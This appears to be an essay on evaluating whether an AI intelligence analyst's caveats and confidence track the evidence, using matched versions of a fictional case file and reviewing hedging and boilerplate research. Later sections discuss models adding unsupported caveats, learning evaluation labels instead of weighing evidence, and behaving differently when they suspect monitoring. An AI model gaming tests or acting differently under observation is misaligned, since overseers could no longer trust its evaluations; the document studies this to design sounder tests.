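The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. They added almost none when Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish a paragraph, many when asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. An AI analyst that knows someone will check its work against Directive 203 may also add unsupported qualifications.

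The rest of the paper, which the models hadn't seen, could support a qualification even when the paragraph didn't. Two doctoral students therefore checked 60 such qualifications against the full papers. Both judged 36 to be redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. For the other five, they disagreed or chose a different label. When both students identified an outright retraction of the authors' claims by GPT-6 Astra, it was usually warranted.

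This method would catch the caveat "This rests on a single source" in the three-source version of the Tarsk file but not in the single-source version, where it is true. Most real files probably justify several common caveats, so an analyst could do well on this check by luck.

### A reader who sees only the caveats

The caveat response measures one caveat at a time, but an analyst might convey the difference between the files through the whole set of caveats. As a second check, the tester shows a reader only the caveats from an assessment and asks whether the file had one source or three. Half of the assessments come from each version of the file, so a reader who guesses would be right about 50% of the time.

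A reader who sees only one caveat can identify the version of the evidence with an accuracy of at most 50% plus half that caveat's response, which is 52.5% for the single-source caveat. If readers who see all the caveats are right 80% of the time, they must be using other caveats to tell the versions apart. For example, the analyst may have kept its stock sentence about a single source but added, when it was true, that nobody could confirm the official's account.

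Readers might also do worse than chance if the analyst wrote heavier warnings about the stronger file, perhaps because three reports gave the analyst more details to qualify. The assessments would then mislead them, and a caveat response for each sentence might not make this obvious.

Some details in a caveat show which version of the file the analyst saw without describing any limit on the evidence. For example, "The rail manager may be mistaken" shows that the file included a rail manager. The tester should replace names and job titles with "a source", but keep a caveat such as "all the sources may have seen the same order", because it describes a limit that differs between the versions.

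Readers also shouldn't learn the right answers as they go. With feedback, they might notice that assessments of the three-source file are slightly longer and judge by length instead of content. A statistical classifier trained on labeled examples would be even better at finding such clues. With 100 judgments, the margin of error is about ±8 points at the 90% level, so showing that readers are close to chance takes several hundred judgments.

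A language model asked to rate an analyst's caveats may give higher ratings just because there are more of them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) used a five-point scale on which a model rated how much a response hedged. More caveats and opposing arguments led to a higher rating, whether or not anything justified them. That scale suits a study of how much models hedge, but an analyst that wrote the same caveats about both versions of the Tarsk file would get the same rating for both.

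Model reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues gave text lower scores after another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10 and soundness scores by 1.12. The drop was larger when the deletions were longer, so lost content may explain some of it.

Four human readers compared GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs with the revisions it wrote for a critical reviewer. They found the revisions harder to read and rated how certain the writer seemed at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the polished paragraphs. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that even redundant caveats make a writer seem less sure. An agency that used a model's scores to choose between drafts could end up choosing ones with more boilerplate, which would leave readers less confident.

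### Caveats that are hard to score

Some caveats, such as "further reporting could change this assessment", are true of every file. No edit to the evidence can make such a caveat false, so the tester can't check whether the analyst drops it when it stops being true. The tester can instead compare how often the caveat appears for a file with little evidence and for a well-supported one.

American securities law requires companies to describe the risks of investing in them, but the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that lists them anyway has to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". An AI analyst could likewise put its general caveats in a separate paragraph, where they wouldn't distract from the specific ones.

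A standing notice, such as an agency's required statement that an AI system drafted the assessment, should appear every time, so its response to changes in the evidence should be zero. The tester should list these notices from the agency's rules before the runs begin, because otherwise almost any stock caveat could pass as one. A standing notice can still be false, so one such as "An analyst has checked all sources" needs its own test, including a version in which no analyst has done so.

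Agencies could also move notices out of the assessments. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes a similar proposal from the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would refer to a general repository of common hazards, such as natural disasters, instead of repeating them.

Rewording can make an unchanged caveat look new. If the analyst writes "a single source" for one version and "one official's account" for the other, both caveats make the same claim and should count as one. A small wording change can also make a false caveat true. For example, "The date of the restart rests on a single source" is accurate in the three-source version if only the official mentioned four months.

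Scorers therefore have to judge the content, and they won't always agree. When Liao and colleagues compared two coding models' judgments of which sentences were unsupported qualifications, the agreement was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It makes sense to have two people score a sample of the assessments and discuss their differences before scoring the rest.

A caveat may also change while the stated confidence stays the same. Suppose the analyst drops the single-source caveat after the tester adds two independent sources, but still gives a restart a 63% chance with moderate confidence. The analyst has registered the new sources without using them in its judgment. An analyst with the opposite fault would raise its confidence to high but still warn that the assessment depends on one person.

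Sometimes, however, the caveats should change and the confidence shouldn't. Starting from the version with one good source, the expected results are:

| Change to the file | "This rests on a single source" | "Both reports come from one person" | Likelihood and analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources support the official | Disappears | Stays absent | Rise |
| The rail manager repeats the official's account | Stays | Appears | Stay the same |
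| The official's record becomes poor | Stays | Stays absent | Fall |

The tester should write such a table before the runs and score the caveats separately from the confidence level. The row about the rail manager is a good test of understanding, because the analyst has to mention the second report without counting it as support.

### Counting hedging words

Counting words such as "may" and "possibly" would be much less work. Researchers who study language models often do this, though their word lists differ. *Who Flips?* (2026) includes "but", "while" and "yet" in its list, and calls its lists lightweight proxies for style. It counts a match anywhere in the text and ignores capitalization, so the month of May counts as a hedge, and so does "distribution", because it contains "but". An intelligence assessment with many dates in May could therefore seem very cautious.

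*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts whole words in four separate groups: words like "might", expressions of personal doubt, contrasts such as "however", and limits such as "usually". Separating them helps, because introducing a counterargument is different from weakening a claim. But "this rests on a single source" contains none of the listed words, while "further reporting could change this assessment" contains "could", so the second, a stock sentence, would score as more cautious.

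Comparing word counts between matched versions at least removes the effect of a model's usual style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtracted the number of words like "perhaps" from the number of words like "clearly", divided by the length of the text, and compared the score for each edited conflict with the score for the original. For an AI analyst, such a score could be a quick first check. If it doesn't change at all between a file with strong evidence and one with weak evidence, the caveats deserve a closer look.

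In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined the separate question of whether a model's hedges reflect its own confidence. They studied expressions such as "I think" and "it is likely" in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had the model answer the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each expression.

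GPT-5's averages were off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 for questions from a different set. "It is likely" can therefore reflect one level of confidence in a history quiz and another in a medical exam. Matched versions of a case file avoid most of this problem because the question stays the same, but a tester shouldn't compare hedges between a file about a weapons plant and one about an election.

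The averages for different expressions were also close together. For most models, the expressions ranked in a fairly consistent order across sets of questions, but largely because sentences without any hedge ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges seems more informative than which hedge it uses.

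Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with accuracy. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini hedged a wrong answer more than a right one 76% of the time on one set of factual questions, but only 54% and 57% of the time on two others. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers asked for a numerical confidence instead, the model gave the right answer the higher number 81%, 74% and 79% of the time.

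They also collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged statements sounded to people, on a scale from 0 to 100. To remove careless answers, they kept only the 12,762 ratings that were close to the average of workers who had followed the instructions reliably. Many of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but some may have come from people who read the hedges differently, and the screening couldn't separate the two.

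Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings, and it predicted a statement's average rating with a typical error of about 7 points. A tester could use a model like this to convert the analyst's phrases into numbers. Those numbers would reflect only a typical reader's interpretation, because the researchers tested the model on statements with at least three ratings left after screening. The model also couldn't detect a false caveat, since "This certainly rests on a single source" sounds confident however many sources there are.

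### Boilerplate in company filings

Accounting researchers mostly measure boilerplate by looking for repeated text. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined the annual reports of 10,452 US companies from 1996 to 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. In the median report, 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences and 67% were in sticky ones.

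This measure could easily be wrong in both directions when applied to intelligence assessments. If most files have one source, "rests on a single source" will appear in most assessments and count as boilerplate, even though it is true and useful each time. A false caveat about "the ministry official's uncorroborated account of the restart order" would not count as boilerplate, because no other assessment contains those words. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the text was informative.

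The cutoffs also vary. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026) uses the approach of a study of Japanese filings that looked for eight-word phrases shared by 30% of companies. After a reform of the disclosure rules, companies wrote more about their risks, but the average boilerplate score barely moved, from 0.329 to 0.328. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) covered more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries and found less boilerplate after companies had to adopt international accounting standards. Such scores can track boilerplate across many documents, but they don't identify which sentences are empty.

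Repetition is often justified. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, Anne Tucker, Susan Navarro Smelcer and Yusen Xia describe their study of 23,828 mutual fund prospectuses. About 80% of the language on strategy and risk came from the previous year. But funds with stable text also had stable portfolios, and the funds that rewrote their text the most made the largest changes to their investments. A fund that tracks the same stock index every year has no reason to change its description. Likewise, an AI analyst is justified in repeating a caveat when two files have the same weakness.

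Some researchers therefore check whether the text changes when the facts do, an idea close to the one behind the caveat response. *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* treats a management discussion as potentially uninformative if it hardly changes after a major economic change at the company. *Beyond Boilerplate* applied a similar approach to the financial reports of US states from 2003 to 2022. States revised the text modestly in response to changes in long-term solvency, but not in response to changes in cash and budgets.

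These comparisons can't isolate the cause of a change as matched versions can, because a company that has a bad year may also get a new finance director who rewrites everything. The comparisons also measure only how much the text changed, so a complete rewrite would register as a large change even if it didn't mention the company's new debts.

Companies have reasons to keep generic warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) found that courts and regulators were less likely to flag longer and more standardized disclosures as inadequate, according to its abstract as quoted in *Generic Risk Factors* (2018). An AI analyst could have the same incentive if its developers train it on the scores of reviewers who penalize a missing caveat but overlook an unnecessary one.

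Requiring caveats can produce boilerplate. Before the SEC required risk factors in annual reports, the companies that discussed them tended to be riskier, as measured by the volatility of their shares. According to Dyer and colleagues, the increase in risk disclosure after the rule came mainly from low-risk companies, and their new text had more boilerplate and fewer specifics. Investors could no longer learn much from the presence of a risk section. An instruction that every assessment must list its limitations might have the same effect on an AI analyst, so the tester should measure how the analyst's caveats respond to changes in the evidence both with and without that instruction.

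## Prompts and training that make confidence follow the evidence

The right instruction can also make a model use evidence it would otherwise neglect. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models that could usually identify the source with the better record, but swapping the sources' records hardly changed the models' choices. The researchers inserted one of four texts just before the final question. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the swap then moved each model's choices.

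| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a ledger, arranged by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule told the model to consider each source's record, the quality of the evidence, whether reports had independent origins and when the events took place. It also warned against counting repetitions as corroboration and against relying on the order of the text. The wording was the same for all 500 scenarios and contained no hint about the answer.

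Restating the facts had a large effect on Qwen3.5-27B even though it added no new information. Arranging the facts in a ledger made little further difference. Adding the rule to the ledger raised the effect by another 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B, so a rule for using the records seems to have helped these models more than a clearer layout.

The 9B model still ignored the sources' records, but it did follow the part of the rule about separate origins. The effect of a separate origin on its choices rose from 36 points with the ledger to 58 with the rule. Size doesn't fully explain the difference between models. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added only the exact number of correct reports for each source. This raised the effect of the swap to 22 and 23 points in the two 27B models above, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size. They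 didn't try the rule on that model.

The additions also had side effects that a tester who checked only the response to track records would have missed. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts lowered the effect of a separate origin from 59 to 45 points. Repeating a report, which should make no difference, began to move the model's choices by 26 points in the opposite direction. With the ledger and the rule, a separate origin had an effect of 73 points, but repetition still moved choices 17 points the wrong way.

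For Qwen3.6-27B, adding the irrelevant material alone raised the effect of a separate origin from 29 to 43 points, and adding the ledger with the rule raised it to 45. Almost all of the improvement seen with the ledger and rule could therefore come from adding text of any kind.

### Analytic standards as instructions

An agency that pastes Directive 203 into an AI analyst's instructions may not get a similar benefit. Most of the directive's rules about uncertainty concern what an assessment must contain, such as a confidence level and an explanation of its basis, and a model can satisfy them by adding sentences. The rule in the experiment concerned how evidence should affect the judgment, which is probably more useful for making confidence follow the evidence.

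The experiment also never tested the rule without the ledger. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) came closer to doing that. It had 13 open models choose between conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Most of the models favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals, but stating a social media user's claim twice was enough to reverse their preference for a government agency. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice weakened the effect, but in most cases they still didn't return to their original ranking of the sources.

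So it is probably safer to give the analyst both a rule and a list of facts to apply it to. A ledger for the shared-origin version of the Tarsk file might look like this:

| Source | Earlier reports | How the source learned of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry official | 7 of 8 correct | Not stated |
| Rail manager | No record in the file | Heard of it from the official |

Zhang and colleagues generated their ledgers from the same records as the scenarios, so the ledgers contained no mistakes. An agency would need a person or a model to extract the facts from the reports. If that step missed the rail manager's conversation with the official, the ledger would list a repeated claim as independent confirmation, and its format would make the error look authoritative. The tester should therefore include the extraction step instead of supplying a perfect ledger.

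The wording of the rule also matters. "Do not treat copies as independent corroboration" is safer than "count each source once", which made two leading models less accurate when reports from the same source were only partly dependent. A rule can also make a model pay less attention to features the rule doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues' rule doesn't mention a source's motive, for example, so a tester who adopts it should include a pair of versions in which only the motive differs.

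Because the experiment recorded only choices, the rule's effect on stated likelihoods and caveats is unknown.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

When instructions weren't enough, Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a claim. A frozen copy of the model answered the prompt without the repetition. They trained the model to give each answer the same probability as the frozen copy did, even when the claim appeared twice. A smaller part of the training objective kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to its original ones.

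The researchers tested the trained model while also prompting it to consider the sources. When a government agency disagreed with an unnamed source, repetition shifted the model's preference by about 10 points instead of 46. Its ordinary preference for the agency also fell, from 30 points to 22. The training prompts had featured only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of sources.

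This method suits any edit that should make no difference, including the placebo edits for Tarsk. It can't teach a model how much a better source should matter, because the training target is the model's own answer from before this training.

### Evidence-state calibration and SuffiCE

To teach a model how far its confidence should move, the training target has to change with the evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li and colleagues used the model's own rate of correct answers as the target. This is the study that withheld scans and test results from medical cases. The researchers call the evidence available for a question at a given moment an evidence state, and define evidence-state calibration by two conditions:

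- Among all the evidence states for which the model has the same confidence, such as 70%, it answers correctly at that rate.
- When the evidence for one question changes, confidence changes by as much as the model's chance of answering correctly.

If *c* is confidence, *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and *s* and *t* are two evidence states for the same question, the second condition is

*c*(*t*) − *c*(*s*) ≈ *p*(*t*) − *p*(*s*)

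Their training method, SuffiCE (short for Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), has three steps. The researchers prepare several versions of each problem with different parts of the evidence. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target. The model then sees each version again, with an instruction to reply "A" if the information is sufficient to answer correctly or "S" if it should seek more. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "A", divided by the combined probability of "A" and "S". If *q* is the share of correct answers, training minimizes

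−*q* log *c* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *c*)

This penalty is lowest when *c* equals *q*. If the model answers a version correctly three times out of ten, a confidence of 30% gives a penalty of 0.61, and a confidence of 90% gives 1.64.

The data came from 200 real emergency admissions with one of four abdominal diseases, 209 cases based on medical exam questions, and 280 questions that require three linked facts. Li and colleagues trained four models and tested them on problems they had held back. For two of the models, the table gives the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate, where 1 would be perfect.

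| Model and measure | Emergency admissions | Exam cases | Linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence before training | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after SuffiCE | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6, stated confidence before training | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6, after SuffiCE | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

SuffiCE improved all four models, but on the medical cases even the trained models' confidence followed the evidence only loosely. The average squared error of the "A" probability fell by 20% to 60%. A simple formula that rescaled the untrained probability achieved much of that reduction, and SuffiCE's error was only 5% to 28% lower than the formula's. But SuffiCE also improved which versions got more confidence than others, and rescaling can't change that ordering.

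The questions with linked facts show what the training adds. In some of them, each fact is needed to look up the next, so the first two of the three supporting paragraphs are almost useless without the last. Given only those two, a model answered correctly 6% of the time. Its average confidence was 71% before training and 16% afterward. Before training, its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, much as an AI analyst's might with every report that mentions Tarsk.

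Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete cases. The model learned which problems were hard, but its confidence followed changes in the evidence less well than after training on all the versions, even with the same number of training steps. This is good evidence that the matched versions themselves caused the improvement.

What Qwen3.5-9B learned about which evidence matters partly carried over to new kinds of cases, but its overall level of confidence didn't fit them. After training on exam cases, where it was correct about half the time, it was too cautious about emergency admissions, where it was correct about 80% of the time. Its squared error on the admissions was 0.167, worse than the 0.124 without training. An AI analyst trained on files about weapons plants might similarly rank files about coups sensibly but be too confident about all of them.

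An agency that can't retrain its analyst could train a separate model to estimate the analyst's success rate. After both models received the same training, Qwen3.8-27B predicted Kimi K2.6's success rates at least as accurately as Kimi K2.6 did.

SuffiCE would be harder to apply to intelligence assessments. The training needs many questions with known answers, and the confidence is the probability the model assigns to a single letter, with reasoning switched off. The method doesn't teach the model to express that confidence in a written assessment or explain it in caveats.

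The target also differs from analytic confidence. A model that has to answer yes or no will be right half the time when a large body of good evidence supports a likelihood of exactly 50%, and also when it knows nothing and guesses. SuffiCE would give both cases a confidence of 50%, although the first estimate is much better founded.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Another approach, which doesn't need correct answers, trains models to hedge according to how consistently they answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For a given answer, they calculated the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it. They converted this share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" for more than 90%, and had another model work the phrase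 into the answer. Then they trained the original model on the hedged answers.

The researchers scored how well hedges matched consistency on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The three models they tested scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Before training, this model named one person as the director of *Two of Us* without hedging. After training, it named someone else and called that answer "unlikely".

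This helps a reader who wants to know whether the model would give the same answer again. But the model could make the same mistake every time, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that it can still be confidently wrong. They also tested only short factual questions, with no case file.

Suppose that an AI analyst has to answer yes or no about Tarsk. In 90% of its runs it predicts a restart, whether the official's record is good or poor. When photographs show that the presses are gone, it always predicts that the plant will stay closed. The possible training targets then look like this:

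| Version | Consistency of its usual answer | Success rate over many such files | Likelihood of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good source | 90% | 60% | 63% |
| One poor source | 90% | 37% | 34% |
| The presses are gone | 100% | 97% | 3% |

Training on consistency would teach the analyst to write "very likely" for both the good source and the poor one. Its hedges would be faithful to its behavior, but it would still fail the test of source reliability. Training on the success rate would separate the two sources, because the analyst is wrong more often when it relies on the poor one. In the last row, the success rate is the chance that "the plant will stay closed" is correct, so it would have to be converted to give the likelihood of a restart.

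### How a model can learn the test

Training an AI analyst on matched versions may teach it what usually changes between them instead of how to weigh evidence. If the poor source is always graded D, the analyst can learn to lower its confidence whenever it sees a D. It would then pass every test that uses the letter without learning to recognize a source whose unreliability is apparent only from its reports.

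Labels for shared origins carry the same risk. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* changed how records were grouped without changing their content, to measure how grouping affected the weight that models gave the evidence. A model is right to respond to these groups if they show which reports share an origin, but most real reports aren't grouped this way.

An analyst can also learn a rule for when to include a caveat. It might write "The official's past reporting is mixed" whenever the file lists several failed reports and omit the sentence otherwise, but give the same estimate in both cases.

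A model may also behave differently when it suspects an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored. In the Tarsk test, both versions of the file look equally artificial, so suspicion alone shouldn't create a difference between them. But it could make the analyst weigh the official's record more carefully in both versions than it would at work. The tester would then measure a real shift that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

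### Checks against learning the test

**Unlabelled changes.** The tester can replace the official's grade and count of correct reports with the earlier reports themselves and documents that show what happened. In one version, the official correctly predicted seven of eight shipments, and in the other, four of eight. An analyst that relies on a grade or a ready-made fraction will give both versions the same estimate. An analyst that failed to match the reports with the outcomes will also do this, so the tester has to ask about the official's record in a separate run to distinguish the two.

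A file without grades and tidy counts also looks less like a test, especially if the tester adapts it from old reporting and sends it in the usual format. The analyst may still suspect a test. Inserting altered files into the ordinary workload would be more realistic, but someone would have to keep invented reports out of real assessments.

**Held-out kinds of change.** If developers train the analyst on changes in track records and in the amount of evidence, the tester can use changes in a source's motive, access or independence. New case files aren't enough, because an analyst could respond well to the same kinds of change in new files and still respond badly to other kinds. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, tested their model on new kinds of sources, but repetition was still the feature that changed.

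The tester can hold out only the kinds of change that someone has thought of, and these become less useful as tests the more they are used. Once developers see that the analyst ignores changes in motive and adjust the prompt until it responds to them, they have in effect trained it on motive, even if no training file ever mentioned it.

**Placebo edits** catch an analyst that has learned to react to any visible difference. A good placebo for a grade is an unrelated letter in the same format, such as an archive code that changes from B to D while the source grade stays at B. If confidence falls, the analyst is responding to the letter rather than to what it stands for. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends, for conflicts between sources, reporting unjustified changes of answer on matched controls alongside the justified ones. It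 also recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively its claim is written.

An analyst that never changes its answer will pass every placebo test, so the results mean little without also testing edits that should change the answer. One that has learned exactly which labels matter will also pass.

The tester scores the likelihood, the analytic confidence and the caveats together in each assessment, to catch caveats that have no effect on the conclusion. Separate averages can hide this mismatch. Suppose that, with the poor source, 80% of the assessments put the likelihood below 50%, 80% state low confidence and 80% include the caveat about the official's record. All three could occur together in as many as 80% of the assessments or in as few as 40%. At 40%, the analyst is much less useful than someone reading the averages would expect.

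A joint check still can't rule out that the analyst has learned the whole pattern. If its training included the Tarsk versions, it might write "34%", "low confidence" and a caveat about the source whenever the official's record is poor. To test for this, change the background evidence so that it justifies a prior of 60% instead of 30%. The poor source's report should then lead to an estimate of 65%, with the same caveat. If the analyst answers 34% again, it has memorized the result. An answer of 65% shows that it has at least combined the source with the rest of the file, though it may do so only for files that resemble its training examples.
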